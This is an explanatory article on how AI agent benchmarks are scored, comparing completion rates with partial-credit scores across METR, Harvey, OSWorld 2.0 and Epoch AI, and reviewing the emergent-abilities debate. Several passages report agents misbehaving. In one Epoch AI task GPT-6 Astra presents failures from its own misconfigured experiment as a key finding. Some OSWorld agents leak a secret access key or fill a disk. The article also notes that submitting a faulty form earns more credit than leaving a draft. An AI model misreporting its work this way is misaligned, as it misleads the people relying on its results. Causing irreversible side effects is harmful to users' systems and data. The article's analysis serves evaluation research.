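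METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, or 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. METR had told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which was the fault in all four passing changes in the first study. A stricter review might therefore have rejected more.

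The maintainers also looked at changes that had failed the automated tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. For these projects, the tests overstated completion far more than they understated it.

The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR therefore doesn't interpret the results as a basic limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

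Computer-use tasks can have the same problem. In OSWorld 2.0's slide-animation task, a grader that compared only the slides' appearance might have passed GPT-5.5's series of finished images, even though they made the presentation hard to edit.

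## Which score to report, and what each one predicts

Most benchmarks with checkpoints record enough to calculate both a partial score and a completion rate, but publishers disagree about which matters more. Harvey ranks models on its legal tasks by completion rate, while OpenAI published only the partial score for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The choice can change which model looks better and how quickly agents seem to be improving.

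### The case for the completion rate

Grupen and colleagues argue that a legal report that identifies eight of the ten risks in a company purchase is less than 80% useful. Either of the two missing risks could change the economics of the deal, force the lawyers to repeat their analysis or cause trouble after the sale.

The argument is strongest if the user can't tell what is missing. A lawyer who doesn't know which two risks the report left out can't just add them and has to go back through all the contracts, which could take almost as long as writing the report.

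Epoch AI reached a similar view after testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. They still count a task with that score as failed, because a person has to find and fix each mistake. They suspect that the models passed the easier requirements. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that someone could run. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

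Fable 5.1 crossed the threshold on one task, making basic charts. It can usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates the step in its daily work.

But users still have to check every output when the completion rate is well below 100%. Gemini 4 Argon completes about 27% of Harvey's private tasks, and a lawyer who receives 100 of its documents doesn't know which ones are complete. The time saved depends on how much repair the roughly 73 incomplete documents need.

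Suppose a document takes a lawyer ten hours to write and three hours to check, each missed criterion takes an hour to fix, and the agent completes 27% of the documents. If the unfinished documents miss three criteria each, as Argon's roughly do, the lawyer spends an average of 5.2 hours per document and saves almost half the time. If the unfinished documents are so poor that the lawyer has to rewrite them, the average is 10.3 hours, which is slower than working without the agent, even though the completion rate is the same.

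Under the all-pass rule, missing any single criterion also fails the task. Harvey's criteria cover formatting as well as facts and dollar amounts, and a formatting error is usually much easier to fix than a missing risk. LawNext, a legal technology news site, notes that Harvey sells legal AI and that the benchmark reflects its team's choices about what good legal work looks like.

### The case for the partial score

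XLANG Lab added partial credit to OSWorld 2.0 because pass/fail scoring treats a near miss like a complete failure.

GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the benchmark's tasks, earned partial credit on 68% and scored zero on 19%. In the lab's analysis of agent behaviour, the median score among runs that earned any credit was 0.44, so the partial score mostly distinguishes half-finished work from no work.

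The partial score also separates some weaker systems that the completion rate can't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nine of the 108 tasks and MiniMax M3 completed five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their partial scores, 41.5% and 22.3%, are at least three standard errors apart if we treat the two sets of results as independent. But the partial score doesn't separate MiniMax M3, Kimi 2.6 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which are within a percentage point of one another.

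Small numbers of completed tasks also make detailed comparisons unreliable. In Harvey's first results, Grupen and colleagues divided the legal tasks into three groups of practice areas, found that a different model led each group, and concluded that no single model is best for all legal work. But the best overall completion rate was only 7.1%. If each group had about 40 tasks, a 5% completion rate would mean two finished tasks, and one more success could change the leader.

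The partial score can overstate how much an agent's work helps the user. An agent that copies a name, address and employee number into an expense form has satisfied several requirements, but the user would still have to find the receipts and work out the amounts.

### Visible, hidden and irreversible mistakes

The partial score is most informative when the user can see what is unfinished. If a recruiter asks for 20 CVs and the agent delivers 15, the recruiter can count the files and look for the other five. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5.1 produced a graphic crammed with too much information, and a designer could see at a glance that it needed more work. In such cases, a partial score can be a reasonable guide to how much work is left if the weights roughly match the effort each part takes.

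GPT-6 Astra's mistake in another Epoch AI task was much easier to miss. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader would have to check the experiment's setup to find the error. High marks for the rest of the work wouldn't make up for the wrong main conclusion.

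Some mistakes are worse than unfinished work because the user can't undo them. XLANG Lab checked a subset of OSWorld 2.0 tasks for harmful side effects. In one task, an agent could successfully upload a project to GitLab, a code-sharing service, and also leak a secret access key stored in one of its files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, filling the disk.

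For work with irreversible steps, a benchmark should report how often agents cause serious harm, as well as the partial score and completion rate. An agent that leaks a key can make up for it in the partial score with credit for routine steps. The completion rate reflects the leak only if one of the checks tests for it, and even then the leak counts the same as a misspelled name.

The expense task has a similar problem. If submitting the claim is a checkpoint, an agent can score higher by submitting a form with mistakes than by leaving the same form as a draft, even though the user might well prefer the draft.

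### Which scores publishers give

XLANG Lab publishes both scores and treats completion as the primary one. Vals AI also publishes both for Harvey's tasks and ranks models by completion. Artificial Analysis presents the all-pass rate as its main result on the same kind of task.

AI developers are less consistent about which scores they report. Anthropic gave both OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude Fable 5.1 but only partial scores on the product page for Fable 5.2. OpenAI gave only the partial score, 72.6%, in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. A results table labels the figure as partial, but the main text just calls it a score.

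News coverage can omit the partial-credit label. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra scored 72.6% without mentioning partial credit, so a reader could conclude that it finishes nearly three quarters of its tasks. Simular Sai, which had a slightly higher partial score under different test conditions, completed only 28.3%. Vellum, an AI software company, included both scores in its account of the Fable 5.1 launch and labelled them partial and strict.

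The choice of score can also affect where a law firm tries an agent first. Completion, averaged over all the models Vals AI tested, was highest in energy and natural resources, at 30.5%, while the three areas with the highest criteria pass rates were intellectual property, corporate deals and data privacy.

### Why completion can rise suddenly

In the independent-checkpoint model with 27 checkpoints, raising the pass rate from 94.4% to 99% raises the completion rate from about 21% to 76%. Anyone following only the completion rate would see a sudden improvement, even though the partial score rose by less than five points.

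Researchers had reported that some abilities, which became known as emergent abilities, were missing in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same product formula to a language model's arithmetic answers, using tokens (short pieces of text such as digits) instead of checkpoints. Steady improvement on each token can then look like a sudden rise in correct answers, especially when the answers are long. They acknowledge in a footnote that errors aren't really independent, but say the results still resemble the reported jumps.

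They tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the whole answer to be right, performance on long answers seemed to jump as models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got whole answers right, which the original tests had been too small to show.

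Real progress at low completion rates could also go undetected on a benchmark with 108 tasks, where the lowest possible rate above zero is 0.9%. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would have a 58% chance of completing none of the tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined abilities that other researchers had classified as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact answer and the other scoring only the model's top choice. Schaeffer's team even produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing suitable scoring rules.

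### Replies to Schaeffer and colleagues

Jason Wei, who helped identify many of the reported jumps, accepts the mathematics but defends the scoring. He argued that for arithmetic the right answer is all that matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* This is close to Harvey's argument. If someone needs a complete answer, a sudden rise in complete answers matters, even if the underlying ability improved gradually.

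Other replies dispute that scoring explains all the jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that popularised the term, had already found jumps on all three tasks it checked with measures that give partial credit. This evidence is limited because Schaeffer and colleagues classify at least one of those measures, a version of ROUGE, as nonlinear or discontinuous too.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers a stronger test. It measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. This probability can rise gradually even when a model's top choice doesn't change. Performance still began to improve only after the models' average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*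 (2025) also found abrupt changes using continuous measures. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the claim that abilities emerge suddenly as contested.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained how to predict which measures would show a jump. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that token edit distance is a poor measure of progress on tasks such as word unscrambling, because it correlated poorly with the share of exact answers. A partial score is similarly limited as a predictor of completion if a forecaster doesn't know how the two are related.

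### Forecasts when failures cluster

On OSWorld 2.0, the two scores are far from following $p^n$. The next table compares two forecasts for tasks with 27 checkpoints. The first assumes that checkpoints are independent. The second uses the Beta mix of easy and hard tasks fitted to Claude Opus 4.8 and keeps the correlation between checkpoints at about 0.6 as the partial score rises.

| Partial score | Completion, independent checkpoints | Completion, Beta mix |
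|---|---|---|
| 54.8% | about 0% | 21% |
| 77.9% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 90% | 5.8% | 73% |
| 94.4% | 21% | 84% |
| 99% | 76% | 97% |

As the checkpoint pass rate rises from 94.4% to 99%, task completion rises by 55 percentage points if checkpoints are independent, but by 13 in the Beta mix. Most of the increase in the mix happens more gradually and at lower pass rates, because the agent finishes its easier tasks well before it becomes reliable on the rest.

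Fable 5.1's partial score of 77.9% allows a rough test of the Beta mix, which predicts 49% completion. The observed rate was 41.7%. The error could come from the revised tasks and grading or from a change in the correlation, but the prediction is much closer than the 0.1% we get by assuming independence.

In strict chains, increasing the conditional pass rate from 94.4% to 99% still raises completion from 21% to 76%, but the partial score also rises, from 49% to 87%.

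The legal benchmark is closer to the sudden pattern because failures on its criteria are only weakly correlated. If Argon passed 99% of the criteria instead of 96.3%, with the same correlation and 55 criteria per task, its completion rate would rise from 27% to about 70%.

These forecasts assume that improvement is spread across tasks in a particular way. An agent might get better at typing and clicking without learning to reread the team chat for late changes. It would earn more partial credit but still fail the tasks that depend on those changes. Another agent might learn only to check its work at the end, and finish many more tasks with little change in its partial score.

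### How precise the scores are

A completion rate measured on a limited number of tasks is also uncertain. If we treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger set of similar ones, with one run each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{N}}$$

For Opus 4.8's 20.6% on 108 tasks, this is 3.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 13% to 28%.

Running each task more than once reduces the standard error, but how much depends on why the results vary. With five runs per task, the standard error would fall to 1.7 points if all tasks were equally hard. Under the Beta mix fitted to Opus 4.8, it would fall only to 3.5 points, because the agent would mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. A much smaller error would require more tasks.

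Comparing two agents task by task can be more precise than comparing their completion rates, but it requires published results for each task. Opus 4.8 completed about 22 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14, but these totals don't show how many tasks both completed. If Opus 4.8 completed all 14 of the tasks that GPT-5.5 did, the eight tasks on which they differed would all favour Opus 4.8. A split that one-sided would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If they had only four completed tasks in common, the split would be 18 to 10, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

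Some publishers already show the uncertainty in their scores. Vals AI's charts include standard errors. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores on APEX-Agents, another agent benchmark, of 45.0% ± 4.1% for Fable 5 and 42.5% ± 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each margin is larger than the 2.5-point difference between the models.

### What a benchmark report should include

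A reader needs both the task completion rate and the partial score, with the partial score clearly labelled. They also need to know how many checkpoints each task has, how the publisher weighted them, and whether the partial score averages over tasks or pools the checkpoints from all tasks. Vals AI recently changed its criteria pass rate so that a criterion no longer needs a pass from both AI judges to count. This raised the published rate, although the rule for completing a task stayed the same.

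The report should also name the test version. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, using the official settings and only the offline tasks, while Anthropic lists it at 75.4%. On the legal benchmark, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private set because they were impossible to satisfy. These were only about 0.3% of the criteria, but if each had been in a different task, they would have made 14% of the tasks impossible to complete.

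The distribution of task scores shows how far agents got on tasks they didn't finish. A count of zeros, partial results and completed tasks would help, but a list of every task score would be better because readers could count near misses, apply their own passing threshold and compare two agents task by task. Results for individual checkpoints, along with clean-start tests where practical, would help explain why failures cluster.

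Repeated runs show whether an agent's successes are predictable. Suppose two agents each complete 20% of their tasks. One always completes the same fifth, while the other has a 20% chance on every task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 20% of the tasks, and the second on only about 0.03%. A user could safely give the first agent the kinds of work it always finishes, but would have to check everything from the second.

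Results by task length should include the number of tasks in each group. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed 19% of the tasks that take a person 45 to 90 minutes. That group has only 21 tasks, so the standard error is nearly nine percentage points.
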